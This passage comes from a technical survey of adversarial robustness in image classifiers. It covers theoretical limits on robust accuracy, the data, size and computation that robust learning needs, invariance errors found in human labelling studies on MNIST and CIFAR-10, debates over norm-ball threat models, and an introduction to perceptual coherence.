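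Measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that photographs are densely packed too. But nobody has measured how much of each class lies close to another class's core, which would require knowing the distribution and not just a sample.

### Limits estimated from real images

Other theorems show that an attacker can reach a classifier's errors from almost everywhere if the data is concentrated. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated how strong this effect is on real images. They looked for a set of images that a classifier could get wrong but that an attacker could reach from as few other images as possible. For the ℓ∞ norm, they grouped the images into dense clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They then counted the test images within ε of that error region. They proved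 that a search of this kind converges on the true limit as the numbers of boxes and images grow.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they found an error region that contained 5.94% of test images and had 18.13% within reach, counting the errors themselves. So concentration doesn't prevent a classifier with 94% clean accuracy from having 82% robust accuracy. They also matched the size of the error region roughly to the error rates of robust classifiers of the time:

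| Dataset and budget | Images in the error region | Images within reach of it | Images on which attacks beat the robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 52.96% |

In the first row the classifier was already near the estimated limit. Concentration accounts for only about a tenth of the failures in the second row and a little over half in the third. The gap on CIFAR-10 has narrowed since then. The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 6.3% clean errors, fails on 26.3% of images under attack, compared with an estimated limit of 18.13% for a similar error rate. A better search could find an error region with fewer images near it, so the true limit may be lower than these estimates.

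Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that this method allows the hypothetical classifier to make errors where no trained classifier would. Suppose there are two bell-shaped clusters of points, one for each class, with the true boundary halfway between them. The errors hardest for an attacker to reach lie on the side of a cluster farthest from the boundary. These are the easiest points to classify, so a trained classifier would get them right and make its errors near the boundary, where an attacker can reach them more easily.

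The location of a classifier's errors can make a large difference to how many points an attacker can exploit. In one example, two clusters are centred at −2 and +2 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier gets 1% of points wrong. If the errors are at the far end of one cluster, an attacker who can move a point by up to 0.5 can reach them from about 3% of points. If the errors are next to the boundary, the attacker can reach them from about 7.5% of points.

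To keep the errors realistic, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, for which several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They define an image's *label uncertainty* as

1 − (share of people who chose the assigned label) + (largest share who chose any other label)

If 70% of people call an image a cat, 30% call it a dog, and the dataset labels it "cat", the image's label uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. The value is 0 when everyone agrees with the dataset and 2 when everyone agrees on a different label. Zhang and Evans found that images that leading classifiers misclassify have much higher label uncertainty than random images. They repeated the search but allowed only error regions whose average label uncertainty was about as high as that of real classifiers' errors. The estimated limits on robust accuracy fell well below the earlier ones, which suggests that ambiguous images explain more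 of the vulnerability than concentration does.

The corrected limit applies only to classifiers whose mistakes resemble those of current ones. A classifier that got the ambiguous images right, or made fewer mistakes overall, could exceed it. Ambiguity is also consistent with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because an image that half of people call a cat and half call a dog can still be far, in pixel values, from every other photograph in the dataset.

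### How much more data robust learning can need

If robust classifiers exist, the poor results of training need another explanation. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues suggested that robust learning needs more data. They studied two classes whose inputs come from Gaussian distributions with different means. According to the summary in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024), one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that is robust to an ℓ∞ budget ε takes at least about ε²√d/log d examples, where d is the number of values in an input.

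A small calculation shows why a robust classifier takes more examples to learn. Suppose each input has 10,000 values. In the first class, the mean of each value is either +1 or −1, in a pattern the learner doesn't know. The second class has the same means with opposite signs. In both classes, each value has noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner uses a single example of the first class as its weights and labels new inputs by the sign of the weighted sum. For inputs from the first class, the sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

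The weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4, so an attacker who can move every value by 0.5 can lower the sum by 0.5 × 4 × 10,000 = 20,000, and nearly every input gets the wrong label. Without an attack, the noise in the weights does little damage, because it is unrelated to the noise in new inputs and the products mostly cancel. But an attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that every change lowers the sum. If the learner averages 25 examples, the average size of the weights falls to about 1.2, the attacker can lower the sum by only about 5,800, and nearly all inputs keep their label.

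Prach and Lampert constructed a task with a far larger gap. Each input has d − 1 values that are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each pattern. The last value is tiny, and its sign also gives the label. Reading that sign gives perfect clean accuracy without any training data. An attacker can set the last value to zero, so a robust classifier has to know the table. With the table, it can round each of the other values to +1 or −1 and look up the label, which works against any change smaller than 1. But the table has 2^(d−1) entries, and seeing one of them tells the learner nothing about the others. After n examples, average robust accuracy is at most

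1/2 + n/2^d

With 31 values per input and a million examples, this is 50.05%, barely better than guessing.

They also proved that if d-dimensional inputs have values between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust to an ℓ∞ budget ε, then a nearest-neighbour classifier with about 37 × (1/ε)^d examples reaches 99% robust accuracy at half that budget. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, the required number of examples has more than 4,600 digits. Assuming only that classes are separated is therefore far from enough to make learning practical, and any method that works on photographs must use more of their structure.

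### Low-magnitude directions in CIFAR-10

The arbitrary table is an extreme case, since photographs of cats have more in common than their label. Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10 still has directions that reveal the class even though images vary very little along them, similar to the tiny last value. They used principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. CIFAR-10 has 3,072, and they trained networks on versions of the images that kept only some of the components.

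| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so ordinary networks can extract a good deal of information from directions in which images hardly differ. The last 1,024 components are certainly useless to a robust classifier. CIFAR-10 channel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which puts two typical images about 0.28 apart in these directions. The ℓ2 budget in the experiment was 36/255, or 0.14, so an attacker could move both images to the same point in these directions.

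This reasoning is less decisive for the 2% of variance outside the first 512 components, where typical images are nearly 3 apart. Prach and Lampert provide better evidence in another experiment, where they kept the first 16 components and everything after the 512th, and removed those in between. An ordinary network still reached 86% accuracy on the test set, but robust training reached only 35%. On the full images, one of their networks could reach either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on the training loss. So robust training depends much more on the middle components than ordinary training does.

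The robust networks in these experiments are *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that the output can never change by more than the input does. This gives a certificate for each image with little extra computation, but it also restricts what the network can compute. To check whether the restriction was the problem, Prach and Lampert trained such networks for 3,000 passes through the data without the usual random crops and flips. One network had nearly perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even for changes of size 1, so it had enough capacity to fit them robustly. However, it did much worse on the test images.

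Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five percentage points, with total computation held constant. More computation on the same data helped much less. If the trend continued, going from 61.7% to 90% would take between five and six doublings, or roughly 2.5 million images instead of 50,000. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the curve for MNIST flattened as accuracy approached 100%. Even so, the improvement was steady, unlike with the arbitrary table, where a million examples barely help.

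### Model size

Robust classifiers may also need more parameters than accurate ones. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, studied how a network's size limits its *class stability* S, the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider classifiers that fit n training examples better than any classifier of the same kind could fit the whole distribution, which happens when a network memorises noisy labels. In high dimensions, they show that with high probability every such classifier satisfies

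S < C · √(p / (n·d))

where p is roughly the number of parameters, d is the number of values in an input, and C depends on the data and on how closely the classifier fits the noise. Quadrupling the number of parameters doubles the largest stability the bound allows. A classifier with about as many parameters as training examples has a stability of at most about C/√d, which is very small for images. To keep it from shrinking as d grows, p has to be of the order of n·d. For CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million. The unknown constant C means this is a guide to how size must grow, not a minimum for a particular network.

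The theorem extends a 2021 result by Bubeck and Sellke about smooth functions to classifiers, whose output jumps from one label to another. It assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, the same kind of concentration the impossibility theorems rely on, but photographs may not. If images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, d is the dimension of that surface and the required size is much smaller. The theorem also assumes that no available classifier is perfect, which can fail when the classes are cleanly separated.

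On MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks were more stable and more accurate on test images. This fits the theorem, but average distance to the boundary is a weaker measure than robust accuracy, because a few distant inputs can keep the average high even when many others are close. Prach and Lampert's results suggest that network size is not currently the main obstacle on CIFAR-10, since their networks could already fit the training set robustly. Larger networks may be necessary once there is much more data.

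### Computational hardness

Even with enough data and a large enough network, finding the right weights could take too long. Bubeck and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples may result from limits on computation. They constructed a task where an accurate classifier is easy to find and the data contains enough information to learn a robust one, but a broad family of efficient algorithms cannot do so.

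A cryptographic construction by Degwekar and colleagues shows why a robust classifier can exist but be hard to learn. As *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) describes it, each input begins with one bit that gives the label. The rest encodes a random string x and one further bit with an error-correcting code, so a reader can recover both even if an attacker alters a fraction of the bits. The further bit is F(x) in class 0 and the opposite in class 1, where F is a pseudorandom function with a secret key. Someone with the key can classify inputs accurately and robustly by ignoring the first bit, decoding the rest and comparing the further bit with F(x). An efficient algorithm without the key cannot tell the outputs of F from coin tosses, so an attacker can defeat it by flipping the first bit.

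The difficulty here is computation, not lack of data. With a 128-bit key, each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining keys, so 150 examples would almost certainly leave only the right one. But finding it could mean trying up to 2¹²⁸ keys. In Prach and Lampert's task, by contrast, unlimited computation would not help, because the examples don't contain the missing entries of the table.

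These constructions prove that robust learning can be hard, but they rely on inputs that hide their labels cryptographically, which photographs do not do. For some less contrived data, learning robustly takes little extra computation. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) assumes Gaussian inputs and considers classifiers that, for every distance r, have at most a fraction Kr of inputs within r of their boundary. Its algorithm finds a classifier whose error rate is at most η above that of the best such classifier, and the fraction of inputs within r of its boundary is at most a constant times Kr. If Kr is no larger than about η, the running time is about d raised to the power K²/η², ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The best known general method for learning without robustness has essentially the same running time.

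Lange and colleagues' algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels. Guaranteeing robustness directly would require computing the polynomial's highest and lowest values in the ball around each input, which is NP-hard. They instead give the polynomial an extra variable for the ball's radius, and require that moving the input a short distance changes the polynomial's value no more than increasing the radius by that distance does. After some smoothing, setting this variable to r and −r gives bounds on the polynomial's values throughout the ball of radius r. The constraint is simple enough for an efficient algorithm to handle.

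The method is impractical for images because the exponent is on the order of 100 even with K = 1 and η = 0.1. Still, the result shows that robustness need not make learning much slower, at least for Gaussian data.

### Worst-case sample complexity

Hanneke and Shaeiri (September 2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning in the worst case over all distributions. This might seem to contradict the research on sample cost. In the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, a learner must, with high probability, do nearly as well as the best classifier in a fixed class, whatever the distribution of the data. The number of examples needed depends on the class's *VC dimension* v, the size of the largest set of inputs that its members can label in every possible way.

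If some member of the class makes no errors, ordinary learning to an error rate of η with probability 1 − β takes a number of examples proportional to

(v + log(1/β)) / η

If no member is perfect, the η in the denominator becomes η². Hanneke and Shaeiri show that the same formulas hold for robust error, whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make. The best earlier bound, proved in 2019 by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, could be exponentially larger in v. Shortly before Hanneke and Shaeiri, Montasser published the result for the case with a perfect member in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026), using a related method.

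The learner has to combine many classifiers. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed that choosing the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set, an idealised form of adversarial training, can fail even when a perfect robust classifier is available. For some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, every learner that chooses a single classifier from the class fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore train one classifier on each subset of the training examples and take a majority vote.

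When a perfect robust classifier is available, the proof counts the hard examples, meaning those the vote would get wrong if they were left out of training. Suppose there are q of them, and choose for each an altered version that the vote then gets wrong. At least half of the classifiers trained without a hard example get its altered version wrong, while every classifier trained with it gets that version right. So if a classifier gets an altered version wrong, the original example was missing from its training subset. Any particular pattern of at least q/5 mistakes can therefore come from at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets. But at least one sixteenth of the subsets must produce classifiers with that many mistakes, and a class with VC dimension v can produce at most about (eq/v)^v different patterns. These bounds contradict each other if q is more than 60v, so q is at most 60v. With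 m training examples, the expected robust error is then at most about 60v/m, which is 1% for v = 10 and 60,000 examples.

The theorem compares the largest number of examples that ordinary learning could need on any distribution with the largest number that robust learning could need. The two can be equal even if robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning on a particular distribution, because ordinary learning may need unusually few there. Both of the tasks with a gap in the number of examples needed fit this description. The table gives the approximate number of examples each needs for a fixed error rate, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

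| Task | Ordinary learning on this distribution | Robust learning on this distribution | Either kind of learning, worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian classes, linear classifiers | 1 | √d | d |
| Arbitrary table with a tiny extra value | 0 | 2^d | 2^d |

Without the tiny value, the second task would be just as hard for ordinary learning, since an accurate classifier would also need the table. The tiny value is a shortcut that makes ordinary learning easy, and the attacker removes it. The experiments with principal components suggest that photographs contain similar shortcuts, so the theorem is compatible with a large gap on CIFAR-10.

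The theorem also gives no useful figure for modern networks. With 50,000 training images, the bound of 60v/m is below 100% only if the VC dimension v is less than about 830, and a large network's is typically in the millions. Ordinary PAC bounds have the same weakness, although networks are very accurate on clean images. The theorem doesn't make robust learning fast either. The exact vote needs a classifier for every subset of the data. A random selection of subsets is enough, but the number required can still grow exponentially with v, and training a classifier on each one may itself be intractable.

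Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing a vote among several networks, each trained adversarially on a random half of the data. In the theory, voting succeeds in cases where adversarial training of a single classifier fails. Whether voting would improve robust accuracy on photographs is an open question.

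## The case that norm balls measure the wrong thing

Researchers who dispute whether robust classifiers exist, or whether training can find them, accept the norm ball as the right test. Others object to the test itself, because a ball of fixed radius can contain images whose true label differs from that of the image at its centre, and it leaves out many harmless changes that a classifier should ignore. The radius can therefore be too large for some inputs, too small for others, and sometimes both for the same input.

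### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly and someone then alters the image. The classifier makes a *sensitivity error* if it changes its label although the true label is still the same, as GoogLeNet did with the panda. It makes an *invariance error* if it keeps its label although the true label has changed, for example if it still labels a digit "3" after someone has redrawn it as a 5. Writing O(x) for the true label of x, meaning the label people would give it, and x′ for the altered image:

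Sensitivity error: F(x′) ≠ F(x), while O(x′) = O(x)

Invariance error: F(x′) = F(x), while O(x′) ≠ O(x)

Images that people cannot label at all do not count as invariance errors.

Robust accuracy requires a classifier to give the original label to every point in the ball. If the ball around an image of a 3 contains a legible 5, the classifier must label that 5 as a 3 to pass the test.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples. It showed that the class-specific content of almost any ImageNet image can change without any change in a network's activations, but it set no limit on the size of the change to the image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) added a limit, because without one an attack on the final label is trivial. An attacker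 could start with an 8, find an image of a different digit that the classifier mislabels "8", and present that image as the altered version.

A classifier that gives every input the same label makes no sensitivity errors but every possible invariance error. An accurate classifier can make both kinds. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) returns to the task of telling apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1.0 and 1.3. Its classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, and is nearly perfect on test points.

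An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can shrink the coordinates that the classifier uses and stretch the ten it ignores. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now labels it "inner", which is a sensitivity error. An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can stretch only the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still labels it "inner", which is an invariance error. Each attack works on only one sphere, so a tester who tried only one attack would wrongly conclude that the other sphere was safe.

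### When a harmless change is the larger one

Take a handwritten 3 from MNIST, with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If we lower the contrast by moving every pixel 0.2 towards mid-grey, the image is still a legible 3. But redrawing part of a stroke can produce a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. If each of those pixels switches fully between black and white, the two changes have these sizes:

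| Change to the 3 | True label afterwards | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves 0.2 towards grey | 3 | 784 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| 20 pixels switch between black and white | 5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1 |

The harmless change is larger in the ℓ2 norm. A budget of 5.6 would cover the grey 3, but a classifier robust at that budget must also label the 5 as a 3. With a budget of 4, the classifier can recognise the 5, but it may also mislabel the grey 3.

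The ℓ∞ norm ranks these two changes in the right order, and a budget of 0.3 would treat both correctly. But the norm ranks other pairs wrongly. A single white speck in a corner is harmless and has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, while Tramèr and colleagues turned many digits into other digits without changing any pixel by more than 0.4.

Their general argument starts from a definition. A distance is *aligned* with the true labels if, for every input, all inputs with the same label are closer than any input with a different label. Otherwise there is *distance-oracle misalignment*, where "oracle" means the true labelling. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label:

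ε\*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : x + δ belongs to another class }

If the distance is misaligned at x, no choice of ε lets robustness at x rule out both invariance and sensitivity errors. In that case, some input x₂ at distance ε\*(x) has a different label from x, and some input x₁ at least as far away has the same label as x. If ε is at least ε\*(x), a classifier that is robust at x makes an invariance error at x₂. If ε is smaller, x₁ lies outside the ball, so a classifier that is robust at x can still make a sensitivity error at x₁.

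This limits what norm-ball robustness can guarantee, but it doesn't show that every classifier must make one of the errors. Alignment is also a very strict condition. On the two spheres, straight-line distance is misaligned because opposite points of the inner sphere are 2 apart while the outer sphere is 0.3 away, yet a classifier that uses only a point's distance from the centre makes neither error. Misalignment does harm when the budget exceeds ε\*(x) for inputs that matter, and finding out whether the budget is that large requires experiments with people.

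### Redrawn digits on MNIST

The same five researchers ran the first such experiment in 2019 (Jacobsen et al.) and extended it in 2020 (Tramèr et al.). They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers were robust to large changes.

To alter a test digit, their program searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. For the ℓ0 attack, it grouped the pixels that differed into clusters and copied over only some of them, using a generative network to judge which result looked most like a real digit. The median successful ℓ0 attack changed 25 pixels. For the ℓ∞ attack, the program moved every pixel towards the matching image by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

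Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered images. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program's attacks succeeded 55% of the time under ℓ0, and under ℓ∞ they succeeded 21% of the time at 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. Alterations made by hand succeeded 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

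The first two of these rates are probably too high for the 70% rule. Jacobsen and colleagues report 55% and 21% in their table, but counts of 48 and 14 in their text. For ℓ0, people kept the original label on 34 of the 100 images and reached no 70% majority on another 18, which leaves 48 successes. The higher figures may count every image for which a new label was the most popular, even if it fell short of 70%.

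Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often classifiers agreed with people on the digits whose label had changed. Binary-ABS, one of the robust classifiers, first turns every pixel black or white, so a small change to a pixel usually has no effect. The ℓ0-sparse classifier is designed to withstand changes to a few pixels.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ 0.4 | Agreement with people, ℓ0 |
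|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% | 47% |
| ℓ0-sparse | 8% | 19% | 27% | 38% |

The classifiers with the highest robust accuracy did worst on the ℓ∞ images. But the ℓ∞ column at 0.3 covers only about 21 images, so 33% means seven of them. The undefended network in the 2019 experiment agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ images and 54% of the ℓ0 images, which was no better than some of the robust classifiers.

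A comparison that varied only the training budget is more convincing. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same kind of network with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the networks' agreement with people fell as the budget rose.

They also tested a certified classifier, whose designers had proved that it keeps the correct test label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program altered within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about the same as guessing. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, which were no longer right for many of the altered digits.

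### How a classifier can be too robust and still accurate

These results are compatible with the measurements of Yang and colleagues, who found every MNIST test image at least 0.812 away from any training image of a different digit. They measured distances only between collected images. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the dataset contains few of the in-between shapes that people can still read. A classifier can be accurate and robust on the collected images while ignoring changes that matter to people.

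Such a classifier needs a feature that predicts the label in the dataset, changes little under large perturbations and has little to do with what defines the class. Tramèr and colleagues give a real example from MNIST. The number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8, and ℓ∞ noise of 0.4 hardly changes that count, since most pixels start near 0 or 1.

They also constructed a task that isolates the effect. The sign of one value, either +0.5 or −0.5, determines the true label. A second value, either +1 or −1, is nearly unrelated to the label in general but matches it 95% of the time in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second value has 95% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99. But an attacker with this budget can flip the sign of the first value in every input, which changes the true label without changing the classifier's prediction.

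Training on altered examples can discourage such features. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, although those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained networks directly on redrawn digits and tested them on digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand:

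| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people on redrawn digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, with 500 redrawn digits added | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adding the redrawn digits recovered over half of the lost agreement but lowered robust accuracy by about ten points. The order of training also mattered, as accuracy under PGD fell to 52.1% when Rauter and colleagues finished adversarial training before training on the redrawn digits. Ten people had to label the 500 digits because the program's labels were unreliable. Training the ordinary network on the program's labels cut its clean accuracy to 7.9%.

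### Photographs at the usual budgets

Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 let every pixel move by about 77 or 102 levels out of 255, far more than the eight levels usual on CIFAR-10. Most early evidence about photographs also concerns large changes. Jacobsen and colleagues altered an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball with a nearly invisible change, whose ℓ2 norm was 24.3, and separately replaced the ball with a strawberry, a change with a norm of 23.2. They concede that the second case is ambiguous because the picture contains two objects. Both changes are also far outside the usual norm ball, since an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most about 6.1 on a 224 × 224 colour image.

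Tramèr and colleagues cite three findings about smaller changes. On ImageNet, an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and shower curtains are also a class. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people, and changes of 32/255 can blend one class into another. Two research groups had nevertheless tried to train CIFAR-10 classifiers to be robust at 32/255.

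Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide the closest test of the standard CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They ran AutoAttack on their best network and asked people to label altered images that had fooled it. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked test images, so people would score only about 90%. In one case, people no longer agreed that a picture showed a horse.

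This undermines the usual justification for the budget, that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. It also changes what the benchmark scores mean, because the network fails on about 26% of test images under attack, and the original label may no longer fit more than a third of those images. However, the human study was small, and its images came from attacks on a robust network. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, earlier research found that such images fool people more easily than images made by attacking an ordinary network.

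The same budget excludes many changes that people barely notice or don't mind. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) compared ordinary pixel noise with two attacks that alter an image's appearance in less random ways. People chose between altered and original images, so a score near 0.5 means they had no preference. When the noise increased to an average ℓ∞ norm of 0.347 (about 88 levels out of 255, eleven times the CIFAR-10 budget), its score fell from 0.497 to 0.332. The scores of the other two attacks fell only from 0.433 to 0.406 and from 0.476 to 0.437 as their changes grew, and neither drop was significant.

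A different distance formula does not solve the problem. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) asked people when they could just notice a difference between two images. Their judgements did not match any of the pixel norms, a common index of structural similarity, or distances between a network's internal representations. The pixel 3-norm, which hardly anyone uses in robustness research, came closest but still varied considerably. Images that people cannot tell apart may be far apart in pixel distance, and this is the starting point for coherence.

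### When the attacker's metric is unknown

A defender has to choose a norm before training, and an attacker can then choose a different one. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, a network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 kept 92% robust accuracy at that budget. Its accuracy was 7% at a budget of 0.4 and 0% against an attack that could alter 25 pixels. A network trained for the ℓ2 norm had 40% accuracy against the 25-pixel attack but 1% against the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3.

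*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) proved that for some tasks a small classifier can be robust if the learner knows the metric, but no small classifier can be if the attacker chooses the metric after training. In a simplified version of their task, each input contains three encrypted copies of its label, each under a different key. The attacker can alter only one copy, and the metric determines which. The keys are so long that the model has room for only one, so it can decrypt only one copy.

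If the learner knows which copies are protected, it stores the key to one of them, and the classifier is always right. If the metric is chosen after training, the attacker first finds out which key the model holds by replacing one copy at a time and checking whether accuracy changes. The attacker then picks a metric that leaves the copy matching that key unprotected, and replaces that copy with an encryption of the opposite label. The classifier gives the wrong answer because it cannot decrypt the other two copies. A model with room for all three keys would decrypt every copy and take the majority label.

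In the full version there are n copies with keys of length ℓ. A model of size ℓ is enough if the learner knows the metric, and one of size nℓ is enough for every metric in the family. But if the model is smaller than nℓ/2, an efficient attacker can choose a metric that defeats it. The keys are random, so the learner can't compress them, and the encryption makes a partial key useless. In one illustration, a model of size 10¹⁰ is enough for a known metric, but robustness to an unknown one requires a size of at least 2.5 × 10¹². The formula implies an even larger gap for the same parameters.

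The result shows that even when a model can be made robust to each possible metric separately, a model of the same size may not be able to be robust to whichever one the attacker picks. However, it assumes that the encryption is secure, and it does not rule out a large model that is robust to all of the metrics. Like the cryptographic examples of hard learning, this task also hides its labels in a way that photographs do not. The result therefore does not show that an image classifier must choose one norm and fail on the rest.

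### The defence of the norm ball

Mangal and colleagues accept that the norm ball is an imperfect model of attackers. It is too weak because real attackers can make larger changes, and too strong because it gives the attacker control of every pixel. Carlini and colleagues add that the size of a change may not matter in some tasks. For example, someone disguising malware needs the program to keep working but can change as much of its code as necessary.

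Mangal and colleagues defend the norm ball as a minimal requirement and the "bedrock" of broader kinds of robustness. Norm balls are exact enough for proofs, and methods developed for them help with other changes. The rotated versions of an image do not form a norm ball in pixel space, but researchers can limit the angle of rotation and apply similar methods to the angle. Some studies have also found that training for ℓp robustness improves robustness to changes outside the ball.

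Mangal and colleagues also argue that if a meaningless change to the pixels alters a classifier's label, the classifier is relying on something other than the object in the picture. They compare this to a network that identifies dogs by the tennis balls that often appear with them. Such a network may score well on a test set, but it would mislabel a cat with a ball.

Tramèr and colleagues support part of this defence by proving that constructing a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one example of each class would be enough to classify every input, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Critics therefore cannot reasonably expect defenders to find a perfect distance before certifying anything. Less ambitious proposals use distances learned from human judgements or let the radius vary between inputs.

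### When the norm ball is a true minimum

Whether norm-ball robustness is a minimal requirement, as Mangal and colleagues hold, depends on the radius. They prove that a classifier's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy against any attacker who stays within the ball. The proof assumes that the true label is constant within ε of every input in the data, so an altered input has the same true label as the original. They state this assumption openly and regard it as a basic reason for wanting robust classifiers, but the MNIST experiments violate it.

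If ε is smaller than ε\*(x), no image in the ball around x belongs to another class. A classifier that gives every recognisable image its true label then gives the same label to all the images in the ball, so norm-ball robustness is part of any broader guarantee of correctness. If ε is larger than ε\*(x), the ball contains an image from another class. A classifier that labels that image correctly fails the test, so norm-ball robustness at that radius is incompatible with the broader guarantee.

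The standard MNIST budget of 0.3 is too large for some digits, since people gave new labels to 26% of the digits altered by hand within that budget. On CIFAR-10, if Bartoldson and colleagues are right, even a perfect classifier could score at most about 90% at 8/255. Current scores are well below that, so a higher score can still mean fewer sensitivity errors. But a score close to 100% would mean the classifier was making invariance errors.

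A smaller radius would make the requirement valid for more inputs, but no single radius suits them all. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than other pairs are, so a radius small enough to be safe for the easiest pairs offers little protection for the rest.

Adversarial training can also cause invariance errors outside the ball. The network that Tramèr and colleagues trained at a budget of 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it made more invariance errors at 0.3 and above than an undefended network. Even training with budgets below 0.1 increased these errors. Robustness at such a small radius does not require a classifier to ignore larger changes, so the extra errors come from the training method, and a different one might avoid them.

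## Coherence: the same label for inputs that people cannot tell apart

No single radius suits every image, because the size of a change in pixel values poorly predicts what people see. Coherence uses no radius. A classifier is coherent if it gives the same label to any two inputs that a person cannot tell apart, however much their pixel values differ. If a person can tell two inputs apart, the classifier may give them the same label or different ones.

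"Coherence" is not yet a standard name for this requirement. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov (2025) gives the fullest version of it and calls classifiers that meet it "perceptually regular". For these classifiers, he says, the sets of indistinguishable inputs form "coherent coverings", a term from a 1975 book by Julius Schreider. No other research group seems to use the word in this sense, and nobody appears to have published a reply to the theory.

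### Indiscriminability and Doppelgängers

Kamberov takes his central definition from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Two inputs x and y are *indiscriminable* to a person at a given time, written x ≈ y, if the person cannot at that time acquire or use the knowledge that x and y are distinct. Every input is indiscriminable from itself, and if x ≈ y then y ≈ x. But the relation need not be transitive, so x ≈ y and y ≈ z do not guarantee x ≈ z. For example, nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but if grains are added one at a time, the coffee eventually tastes sweeter than it did at the start.

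The neighbourhood of x contains everything indiscriminable from it:

d(x) = { y : y ≈ x }

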